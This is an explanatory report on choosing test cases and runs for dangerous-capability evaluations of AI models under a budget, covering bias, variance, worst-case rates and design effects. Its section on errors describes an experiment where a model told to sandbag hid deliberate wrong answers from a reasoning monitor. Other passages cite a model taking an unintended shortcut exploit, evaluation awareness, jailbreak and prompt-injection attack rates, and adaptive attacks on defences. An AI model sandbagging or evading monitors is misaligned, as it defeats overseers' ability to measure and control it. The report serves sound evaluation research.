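# Choosing which test cases to run when evaluating dangerous capabilities on a budget

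## What is being tested and why only a sample can be run

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and grade the outcome. Developers do this before they release a model, and outside testers often do too. An evaluator may have hundreds of tasks but only enough money or time to run a few dozen, so they have to choose which ones to run and work out what the results imply about the rest.

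In this report, a *test case* is one task or prompt with a rule for grading the outcome. The *pool* is the full list of test cases the evaluator chooses from. A *run* is one attempt by the model at one test case. The *judge* is the program, second AI model or human expert that applies the grading rule.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with its Astra model in September, includes example tests from each of the main risk areas. The cyber example, ExploitGym, is a pool of 869 known software flaws. For each one, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an attack that takes control of a remote machine. A run succeeds only if the model retrieves a secret string from that machine and a second AI model confirms that the attack used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

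The biology example is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves and added three questions to each, for a total of 156 cases. In each question, an experiment has gone wrong and the model must find the mistake. Twelve other PhD scientists answered the questions for comparison. OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%.

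To test autonomous work, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. Astra resolved 78% of them, below the company's threshold for concern.

### From a score to a release decision

These scores matter because developers have committed to act on them. In a 2025 call for better evaluations, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes this as an "if-then commitment": if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer takes a stated step, such as pausing training until safeguards are ready.

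OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that early results for Astra left the company unable to rule out the Critical level in cyber, and that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra was at the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports this decision and says that the company had delayed parts of development and release, and would open the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers first. Anthropic had to choose between two biological levels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with the matching safeguards.

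Going from a score to a decision still takes judgement. OpenAI's description of its Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and no affordable pool of test cases contains many of those. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got in by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recent flaws and had its experts supervise long attacks on real software. Some release decisions depend more on safeguards than on any one score. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep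 pace.

One valid success shows that the model has the capability, whatever the results on other cases. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the model might have succeeded on a case outside the sample or on another run of the same case. Open Philanthropy draws a related distinction between evaluations that can rule out a risk and the harder kind that could rule one in.

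### What a model can do and what it will do

The tests described so far measure what a model *can* do. Because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, a second kind of test measures what a model *will* do when a user makes one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, that chance is 1.4%.

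Refusals make results from the first kind of test hard to interpret. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as its threshold. But the model refused or sidestepped many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. A cleaner approach is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained without the usual refusals. OpenAI does this for some of its Critical-level biology tests.

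The two kinds of test are statistically similar. Each has a prompt or task, a run and a judge, and each case has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that one run of it shows the dangerous behaviour or capability. Methods for choosing cases therefore work for both kinds, though an evaluator must still decide whether to estimate the average of these probabilities or the highest.

### Where the money goes

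The *budget* is the limit on runs, grading time or money. It barely restricts tests made up of short questions, but it does restrict tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. An agent normally sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the one before.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, measured spending on 77 computer tasks with a limit of three hours per run. The third hour accounted for 51% of all spending, compared with 18% for the first. They priced tokens without the discount that providers give for repeated text, so actual spending rises less steeply. The average run cost \$48 across all models and \$397 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tried. Astra's runs cost more when they failed, averaging \$664 on unsolved tasks and \$101 on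 solved ones.

Shorter agent tasks are far cheaper. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) gives median costs of \$0.44 to \$2.47 per run for four leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected prices for three frontier models on software benchmarks, where a run also costs a few dollars. The research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) cost between \$3.90 and \$89.90 each, depending on the model. PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one pass with o1, an older OpenAI model, costs about \$9,500 according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

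| Benchmark | Cases | One pass over all cases | Per case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | \$715–935 | \$1.43–1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | \$641–2,270 | \$1.24–4.39 | Shi and colleagues |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 | \$285–30,581 | \$3.71–397 | Li and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 | about \$9,500 | about \$475 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

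Running each case more than once multiplies the cost, but runs of the same case can end differently, and a single run can't show how much they vary. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large public comparison of agents, spent about \$40,000 on 21,730 runs with one run per case. Eight runs per case would have cost about \$320,000.

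Then there is grading. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 separate criteria. A small AI judge checks one paper for \$66, whereas a stronger one would cost about \$830, roughly twice what the agent spent on the attempt. Human experts are scarcer still, and sometimes there is no substitute for them. When Astra attacked a real browser it reported success after 29 hours, and it took experts to notice that the version it had broken lacked some of the protections of the public release. (Astra broke the public release 12 hours later.)

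New test cases can also be expensive. A testing company told Axios that information about a single unpublished software flaw sells for \$50,000 to \$100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The same article describes outside testers who are limited mostly by time, because they get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and they work over a shared connection that caps their usage.

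At \$397 per run, running every case in a pool as large as ExploitGym once would cost about \$345,000, and running each case five times would cost about \$1.7 million, so evaluators on a budget need to sample.

### Error from the choice of cases

The cases that the evaluator does run are the *sample*. Suppose the pool has $N$ cases and case $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$. The average rate over the pool is

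$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

The evaluator sees only the sample and computes an estimate $\hat\mu$ from it, for instance the share of runs that succeeded. Now imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, with a new sample and new runs each time. The estimates would scatter. Their *bias* is the distance between their long-run average and the truth, $E[\hat\mu]-\mu$. Their *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own long-run average, and its square root is the *standard error*, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the rate itself. The two parts add up to the average squared error:

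$$E\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

If the evaluator draws $n$ cases at random from a much larger pool and runs each once, the estimate is unbiased and its standard error is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$. With a true rate $\mu$ of 30% and 50 cases, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would give an estimate within 13 points of the truth. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, which at Astra's \$397 per run raises the cost from about \$20,000 to about \$79,000.

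Ndzomga (2026) observed this kind of variance in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, where agent rankings varied a good deal across 100 random draws of task subsets.

Bias is the more dangerous of the two because extra runs don't reduce it. An evaluator might, for example, save money by dropping the cases that were expensive to run with earlier models. In Li and colleagues' data, the high costs came from failures. If the new model struggles with the same cases, the evaluator will have kept mostly cases the model can solve, and the estimate will be too high.

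Even running the entire pool leaves some uncertainty about cases outside it. OpenAI ran all 41 of its research bugs, so the 78% result has no error from the choice of cases when it describes only those 41. As an estimate for research bugs in general, it has a standard error of about 6.5 points, under the generous assumption that the 41 were a random draw from all such bugs.

### Errors that no choice of cases repairs

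Everything above takes the outcome of each run at face value. Three things can make that a mistake, even with an unlimited budget for cases.

The first problem is weak elicitation, where the evaluator fails to get the model to show what it can do. The prompt may be poor, tools may be missing, or the run may stop too early. OpenAI calls its own results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" for this reason. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, 42% of the successes came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have dropped one model from fourth place to ninth. There is not always a natural point at which to stop. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a score at "high" spending is not well defined if the score keeps rising with expenditure. On a fixed budget, shorter runs allow more cases, which lowers the standard error but can also lower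 the measured capability.

The judge may also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for one of its cyber benchmarks could not reliably tell whether an attack had used the intended flaw, and added a second AI model to audit the attempts. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, in their original form, an agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the cases. Judge error does the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge recognises a fraction $s$ of true successes and wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of failures, at the same rates on every case. The estimate then centres on

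$$s\mu + f(1-\mu)$$

instead of $\mu$. With $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$ and a true rate of 2%, the evaluator will measure 6.7% on average, more than three times the truth, and a larger sample will only make that wrong number look more precise.

Finally, the model may recognise the test and hold back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 1.8 points, so the drop is nearly nine times as large. When the instructions also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging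 reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag but does not show whether any model does so unasked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

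## Deciding which quantity to estimate

A model can behave dangerously 3.5% of the time on average across a pool of test cases and 80% of the time on the worst case in that pool. An evaluator has to decide which of these rates to estimate before choosing which cases to run, because a sample that estimates the average well can miss the worst case, and a sample of only the worst cases greatly overstates the average.

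*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the choice of which quantity to estimate as part of the statistical method, because neither the data nor the algorithm determines it. The paper uses the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with a different one whose answer is easier to compute. In capability testing, the tempting substitute is the share of runs that succeeded, since it can be computed from any set of results.

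### An invented pool

In an invented pool of 1,000 hacking tasks, the model succeeds in 1% of runs on 900 tasks, 20% of runs on 90 tasks and 80% of runs on 10 tasks. Running every task once would produce 35 successes on average, with 9 from the 1% tasks, 18 from the 20% tasks and 8 from the 80% tasks.

These percentages are elicitation probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many queries have a small but non-zero elicitation probability, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that seem not to work. A single run shows only success or failure, so an evaluator has to estimate the probability from repeated runs. Evaluators don't know the split in a real pool, but here we know it is 900, 90 and 10, so we can check what they would conclude from different samples.

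### Five quantities

The *average rate* is the mean elicitation probability over the pool:

$$\mu = \frac{900(0.01) + 90(0.20) + 10(0.80)}{1000} = 3.5\%.$$

The average success rate is useful for decisions that depend on the total number of incidents, such as how many people to hire to review flagged conversations. If the 1,000 tasks represented equally common requests, a million requests would lead to about 35,000 successes.

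The *number of cases above a threshold* $\tau$ is

$$C_\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i > \tau],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the invented pool it is 10 for a threshold of 50% and 100 for a threshold of 10%. This is the quantity to use when the decision turns on reliability, for instance whether the model can do enough of the steps in an attack that a user could count on it.

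An average score can tell you little about how a model behaves on individual test cases. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two small OpenAI models on 80 conversational prompts, and on average the judge preferred each model about half the time. But one model won more than 75% of comparisons on 23 of the prompts, and the other did so on about 20. They also tested an agent on 27 questions that required web searches. It passed 17 in a single run, but repeated runs suggested that its pass rate was above 90% on only about six.

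The *worst-case rate* is the highest elicitation probability in a stated set of cases $S$:

$$p_{\max} = \max_{i \in S} p_i .$$

For the whole invented pool this is 80%. It matters when one success would do serious harm and somebody may look for it, so it helps in deciding whether safeguards are strong enough for release. In another test, Kher and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but they estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that prompt could use it regardless of how often the model refused the others.

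The *probability of at least one failure in $n$ uses* brings in the scale of use. ("Failure" here means a failure of safety. The model may have done the task perfectly.) If use $t$ has elicitation probability $p_t$ and the uses are independent, the probability is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t).$$

When each use is a fresh random draw from the pool, this risk averages $1-(1-\mu)^n$. For the invented pool, it is 51% after 20 uses and 97% after 100. A developer could use this estimate to decide how many people to include in the first stage of a release. Jones and colleagues point out that the risk can be high even if no individual query has a high elicitation probability, because small probabilities add up over many uses.

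If someone instead makes all $n$ attempts at the same case, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p_i)^n$. The share of cases solved at least once then depends on the spread of the success rates as well as their average. With 20 attempts at each task, the model would solve about 26% of the invented pool at least once, compared with 51% if every task had a rate of exactly 3.5%. The share is lower in the invented pool because extra attempts at the 80% tasks are mostly wasted, while the 1% tasks need far more than 20.

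Published comparisons sometimes set a success rate from one attempt against a success rate from many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the second produced a single final response. On the invented pool, going from one attempt to 392 would raise the score from 3.5% to 98% without any change in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified prompts to an older Meta model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. They add that such mismatches are often not feasible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in great detail.

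Reporting the success rate at several numbers of attempts avoids the confusion. VentureBeat describes such results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model will read. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded well before the 200th. About a fifth had not succeeded by then, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others.

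The last quantity is the *number of distinct failures found*. After $T$ runs it is

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\,u_t ,$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if run $t$ shows a failure, and $u_t$ is 1 if that failure differs from all those found earlier. It serves a developer who wants to know what to fix and when to stop testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer several ways to define "different". A developer might use a fixed list of categories, measure how similar the outputs are, or ask whether the fixes already in place would have dealt with the new failure.

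The number of distinct failures depends heavily on how they are defined. One pass over the invented pool yields 35 on average if each task counts as its own failure, but only 28 if the ten most dangerous tasks all exploit the same flaw. The count also grows with more testing, so unlike the average rate, it isn't a fixed property of the model. To decide when to stop testing, Li, Hays and colleagues therefore use the probability that the next run will reveal a new failure. If each task again counts as its own failure, this probability is about 2.5% for a random draw from the invented pool after one full pass, and 1.4% after five. The average rate remains 3.5% throughout, unless the developer fixes something.

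The count and the average often move together. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for model errors, reports a correlation of 0.86 across models between the number of clusters of similar failures and the average error rate. *ProbeLLM* takes this as a sign that the clusters capture real diversity. That may be right, but the clustering program also has more failures to divide up when a model fails more often.

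### What two samples of 100 would show

Suppose the evaluator can afford 100 runs. One option is to draw 100 tasks uniformly at random from the invented pool and run each once. The share of successes is then an unbiased estimate of the average rate, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.035 \times 0.965}{100}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Most such samples would put the average somewhere between 0 and 7%, which is good enough for many purposes.

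The same sample is a poor way to find the ten most dangerous tasks. Each has a 10% chance of being sampled, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. One that is sampled still shows no success in 20% of runs, so each dangerous task has a $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ chance of being sampled and showing a success. The chance that none of the ten does so is about $0.92^{10}$, or 43%. In that case, the evaluator would have a reasonable estimate of the average but no direct evidence of the tasks that should cause the most concern.

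A success would not clearly point to a dangerous task either. Of the 35 successes expected in a full pass, only 8 come from the 80% tasks, so a randomly chosen success has a 23% chance of being one of those. The evaluator would have to repeat the run to tell whether the success came from an 80% task or was a lucky one on an easier-to-defend task.

Now suppose that the evaluator somehow knows which 100 tasks are the most dangerous and runs only those. The sample consists of the 90 tasks at 20% and the 10 at 80%, and its average rate is

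$$\frac{90(0.20) + 10(0.80)}{100} = 26\%,$$

more than seven times the average for the pool. Running each task a thousand times would only make the 26% more precise. Weights can correct for uneven sampling when every task had some known chance of selection, but here 900 tasks had none.

The table compares the two sets of tasks with the pool, counting each task as its own failure.

| Quantity | Whole pool | 100 random tasks | 100 most dangerous tasks |
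|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 3.5% | 3.5% on average | 26% |
| Tasks with a rate above 50% | 10 | 1 on average | 10 |
| Highest rate | 80% | 80% in 65% of samples, otherwise almost always 20% | 80% |
| Distinct failures expected from one run per task | 35 | 3.5 | 26 |

The dangerous tasks are clearly the better choice for someone who wants to find and fix flaws, because the same 100 runs reveal about seven times as many failures. But putting the 26% in a table of average rates would be a mistake.

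### The highest rate in a sample

It is tempting to estimate the worst-case rate by taking the highest rate in the sample. This can go wrong in either direction.

The error from leaving cases out is always downward. Every sampled case is also in the pool, so

$$\max_{i \in \text{sample}} p_i \le \max_{i \in \text{pool}} p_i .$$

In a random sample of 100 tasks from the invented pool, the highest true rate averages about 59%, while the highest in the whole pool is 80%. The gap would remain even if the evaluator ran the sampled tasks enough times to learn their rates exactly.

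With only a few runs per task, though, the evaluator sees frequencies rather than true rates, and the highest of many noisy frequencies tends to be inflated by chance. If each of the 100 random tasks gets a single run, the highest observed frequency is 100% whenever any task succeeds, which happens in about 97% of samples. Five runs per task are better but still not enough. Among the 90 tasks with a true rate of 20% alone, at least one will almost certainly succeed three or more times in five runs, and there is a 45% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times, giving it an observed frequency of at least 80%.

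The general argument is short. Let $\hat p_i$ be the observed frequency for case $i$, and let $i^*$ be the case with the highest true rate. The largest observed frequency is at least as large as $\hat p_{i^*}$, whatever happens in the runs. Taking averages over repeated experiments on the same cases gives

$$E\Big[\max_i \hat p_i\Big] \ge E[\hat p_{i^*}] = \max_i p_i .$$

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the highest observed rate is an unbiased estimate of the highest true rate only when every case with that true rate is certain to rank highest in the data. It also explains that, for most kinds of data, no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in all situations.

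One remedy is to pick the apparent worst case from one batch of runs and use a fresh batch to get an unbiased estimate of its rate. But that case may not be the true worst, so the procedure underestimates the worst-case rate on average, as van Hasselt proves for a family of such methods. This bias may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to show that the worst-case rate is *at least* some value, but not to one who wants to show that it is *at most* some value.

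Groups of cases have the same problem. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that if the evaluator uses noisy results to select the worst tenth of items, that tenth will look worse than it is. It likewise suggests splitting the responses.

### Whose average?

Every average is an average over some distribution of cases. If a user attempts case $i$ with probability $q_i$, the average rate for that user is

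$$\mu_q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i p_i .$$

The 3.5% comes from setting every $q_i$ to 1/1,000. An attacker who spends half their attempts on the ten most dangerous tasks and spreads the rest evenly over the pool will succeed about 42% of the time. An attacker who always picks one of those ten will succeed 80% of the time. No choice of $q$ gives a higher rate, so the worst-case rate is also the average rate for an attacker who knows the pool perfectly.

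The relevant distribution may include test cases outside the pool. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

To estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use, a developer can sample from real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next response. They compared this simulation with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at misbehaviours that both methods covered and whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models.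 The simulation correctly predicted whether these became more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

The predicted rates were less reliable. The prediction was 21 times too low for one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to the choice of conversations. Simulating representative traffic is also likely to miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues still regard deliberately difficult tests as crucial for such risks.

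Attackers are a different matter, because they don't draw from a test pool at random. They can concentrate on whatever works, and they can change their approach for each request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the best single attack, applied to every input, from the best attack for each input. If $h(a,x)$ is the harm from attack $a$ on input $x$, and both kinds of attacker have the same attacks available, then

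$$\max_a E_x[h(a,x)] \;\le\; E_x\Big[\max_a h(a,x)\Big].$$

Suppose one attack always works on half of the inputs and never on the rest, and a second attack does the reverse. Either one alone succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can choose between them for each input always succeeds. An evaluator who tried both attacks on every input and averaged over all attempts would report 50%.

Attackers can also write prompts that are not in the pool, so even the pool's maximum is not an upper bound on their success. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises many academic tests of defences for using fixed attacks, since an attacker who knows the defence will probably optimise against it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), several defences that had low attack success rates on a fixed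 benchmark let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacks adapted to them. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on every case, so the researchers used a subset of 40 cases that were already vulnerable. The 50% therefore shows how badly a defence can fail, but it doesn't estimate the average over the full benchmark.

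## Setting the number of tasks and runs

To estimate an average rate, an evaluator should usually spread the budget over as many tasks as possible and run each once. An extra task helps more when it differs more from the tasks already in the sample.

### Similar tasks count for less

The standard error $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$ is valid only if the cases are independent draws. But many pools contain families of similar cases, such as one question with different numbers filled in. A model that solves one member of a family will probably solve the others, so the second member adds less information than the first.

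Suppose the sample has $n$ cases in families of $m$. Each result has variance $\sigma^2$, and two results from the same family have correlation $\rho$. Each case then contributes its own variance plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of $m-1$ others, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term is the *design effect*. Dividing $n$ by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision.

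OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has this structure, with three questions about each of 52 protocols. If its 156 questions were independent, Astra's score of 48.4% would have a standard error of 4.0 points and would be three standard errors above the 36.4% threshold. If answers about the same protocol had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 78. The standard error would then be 5.7 points, putting the score only 2.1 standard errors above the threshold.

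The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. The correlation between questions on the same rule averages 0.896 across 30 models, so the design effect is about 40 and the benchmark gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the correction increases the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

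Even weak correlations within families matter if the families are big. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but it produced a design effect of almost 2. For one pair of models, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, accounting for the correlation raised the number of questions needed to separate them from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

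These calculations require knowing which cases belong to the same family. If the families aren't labelled, an evaluator can group prompts by text similarity, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. It found that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent samples than prompts.

### More tasks or more runs

Repeated runs of one task are a family as well. Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ tasks at random and runs each $k$ times. The estimate can miss the true average because the sampled tasks are unusually easy or hard, or because the runs were lucky or unlucky. The first source of error depends on the between-task variance and the second on the average within-task variance:

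$$\sigma_b^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i).$$

Averaging over $n$ tasks divides the first by $n$, and averaging over all $nk$ runs divides the second by $nk$. For a pool much larger than the sample,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

If the budget fixes the total number of runs $nk$, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs among tasks. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, so one run per task is best.

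In the invented pool of 1,000 hacking tasks, $\sigma_b^2$ is about 0.0089 and $\sigma_w^2$ is about 0.0249. The table shows four ways to allocate 100 runs.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 points | 5% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.6 points | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4 points | 14% |

Going from 100 tasks to 20 doubles the variance. It also triples the chance of seeing no successes, which an evaluator might mistake for a sign of safety.

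*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar penalty on MMLU, an older knowledge benchmark, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using all 200 available questions before adding new wordings of them.

Agent evaluations also commonly use single runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, runs each model once, as its predecessor OSWorld did. It attributes OSWorld's choice to the cost, up to thousands of dollars per model, and to the expectation that luck would largely average out over more than 300 independent tasks.

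### When repeats are worth paying for

Repeats make sense when a new task costs much more than another run. If each task costs $c_t$ to create and each run costs $c_r$, a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_t + k c_r)$ tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)(c_t + k c_r).$$

Multiplying out leaves one term that grows with $k$, $\sigma_b^2 c_r k$, and one that shrinks, $\sigma_w^2 c_t/k$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per task is

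$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}.$$

In the invented pool, a task that costs as much as nine runs is worth running about five times. For a hacking task built on an unpublished software flaw, the formula gives 19 to 27 runs if the flaw costs \$50,000 to \$100,000 and each run costs \$397.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same calculation to a coding benchmark where the within-task variance was only 0.28 times the between-task variance. Repeats became worthwhile once a problem cost about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem were best when it cost about 88 times as much. Getting $k$ somewhat wrong did little harm. Using five runs widened the confidence interval by 1.3% when 16 would have been best, and by 9% when 1.6 would have been best.

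If an evaluator has already run every task in the pool and the claim concerns only that pool, the between-task error is zero and only repeats can reduce the remaining error. Giving more runs to tasks with uncertain outcomes works better than repeating every task equally. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average this way. Repeats are also needed to answer questions about individual tasks, such as how many have a success rate above 50%.

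The last reason to repeat runs is to measure how noisy they are. Suppose the model always succeeds at half of the tasks in one pool and always fails at the rest, while in another pool it succeeds at every task half the time. One run per task gives a score of about 50% in both pools, so the evaluator can't distinguish them from a single set of runs. The score is exact for the first pool, but for the second it would change if the evaluator ran everything again.

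Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that a small number of repeats can settle this. Two runs of task $i$ disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates $\sigma_w^2$. They wanted to estimate the score from five runs of each of 880 coding tasks, using only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. Their method gave narrower 95% confidence intervals than picking 1,100 of the full 4,400 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

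The method doesn't always give narrower intervals. When Cheng and colleagues skipped some tasks so they could repeat others more often, the intervals were typically about 30% wider than with random picking. On agent records where each run could include two attempts, their main interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

One run per task is enough to estimate a standard error if the tasks are a random draw from a much larger population, because the spread of results across tasks already includes the noise between runs. Repeated runs are needed to separate that noise from the differences between tasks, and so to estimate how precise the score is for a fixed pool of tasks.

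### How many tasks a decision needs

A sample is big enough when it can support the decision that depends on it. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval will lie entirely on the correct side of a threshold. If the true rate is a distance $d$ from the threshold, this takes about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\mu(1-\mu)}{d^2}$$

independent cases, where 7.84 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$. With a rate near 50%, a distance of 12 points requires about 136 cases and a distance of 3 points about 2,180. The evaluator doesn't know $d$ in advance, but can decide how small a difference would matter.

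*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) measured how the number of tasks needed to compare two agents varies in practice. It took complete public results for pairs of agents and revealed the tasks gradually, in many random orders. At each point, a decision rule either determined whether the first agent beat the second by a chosen margin or left the comparison unresolved. The rule reached a conclusion only if at least 95% of resamples of the observed tasks agreed and the observed tasks included every group of tasks in rough proportion to its size.

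Huang considered a share of the tasks large enough if the rule was wrong at most 5% of the time in each direction and left at most a quarter of the comparisons unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed for any lead | For a 5-point lead | For a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
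| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On the two SWE-bench sets, the rule more often failed to reach a conclusion than reached a wrong one. With a quarter of the Verified tasks, it was rarely wrong about which agent was ahead, but it reached no conclusion in 94% of comparisons. Reporting only the error rate would make this look like a success.

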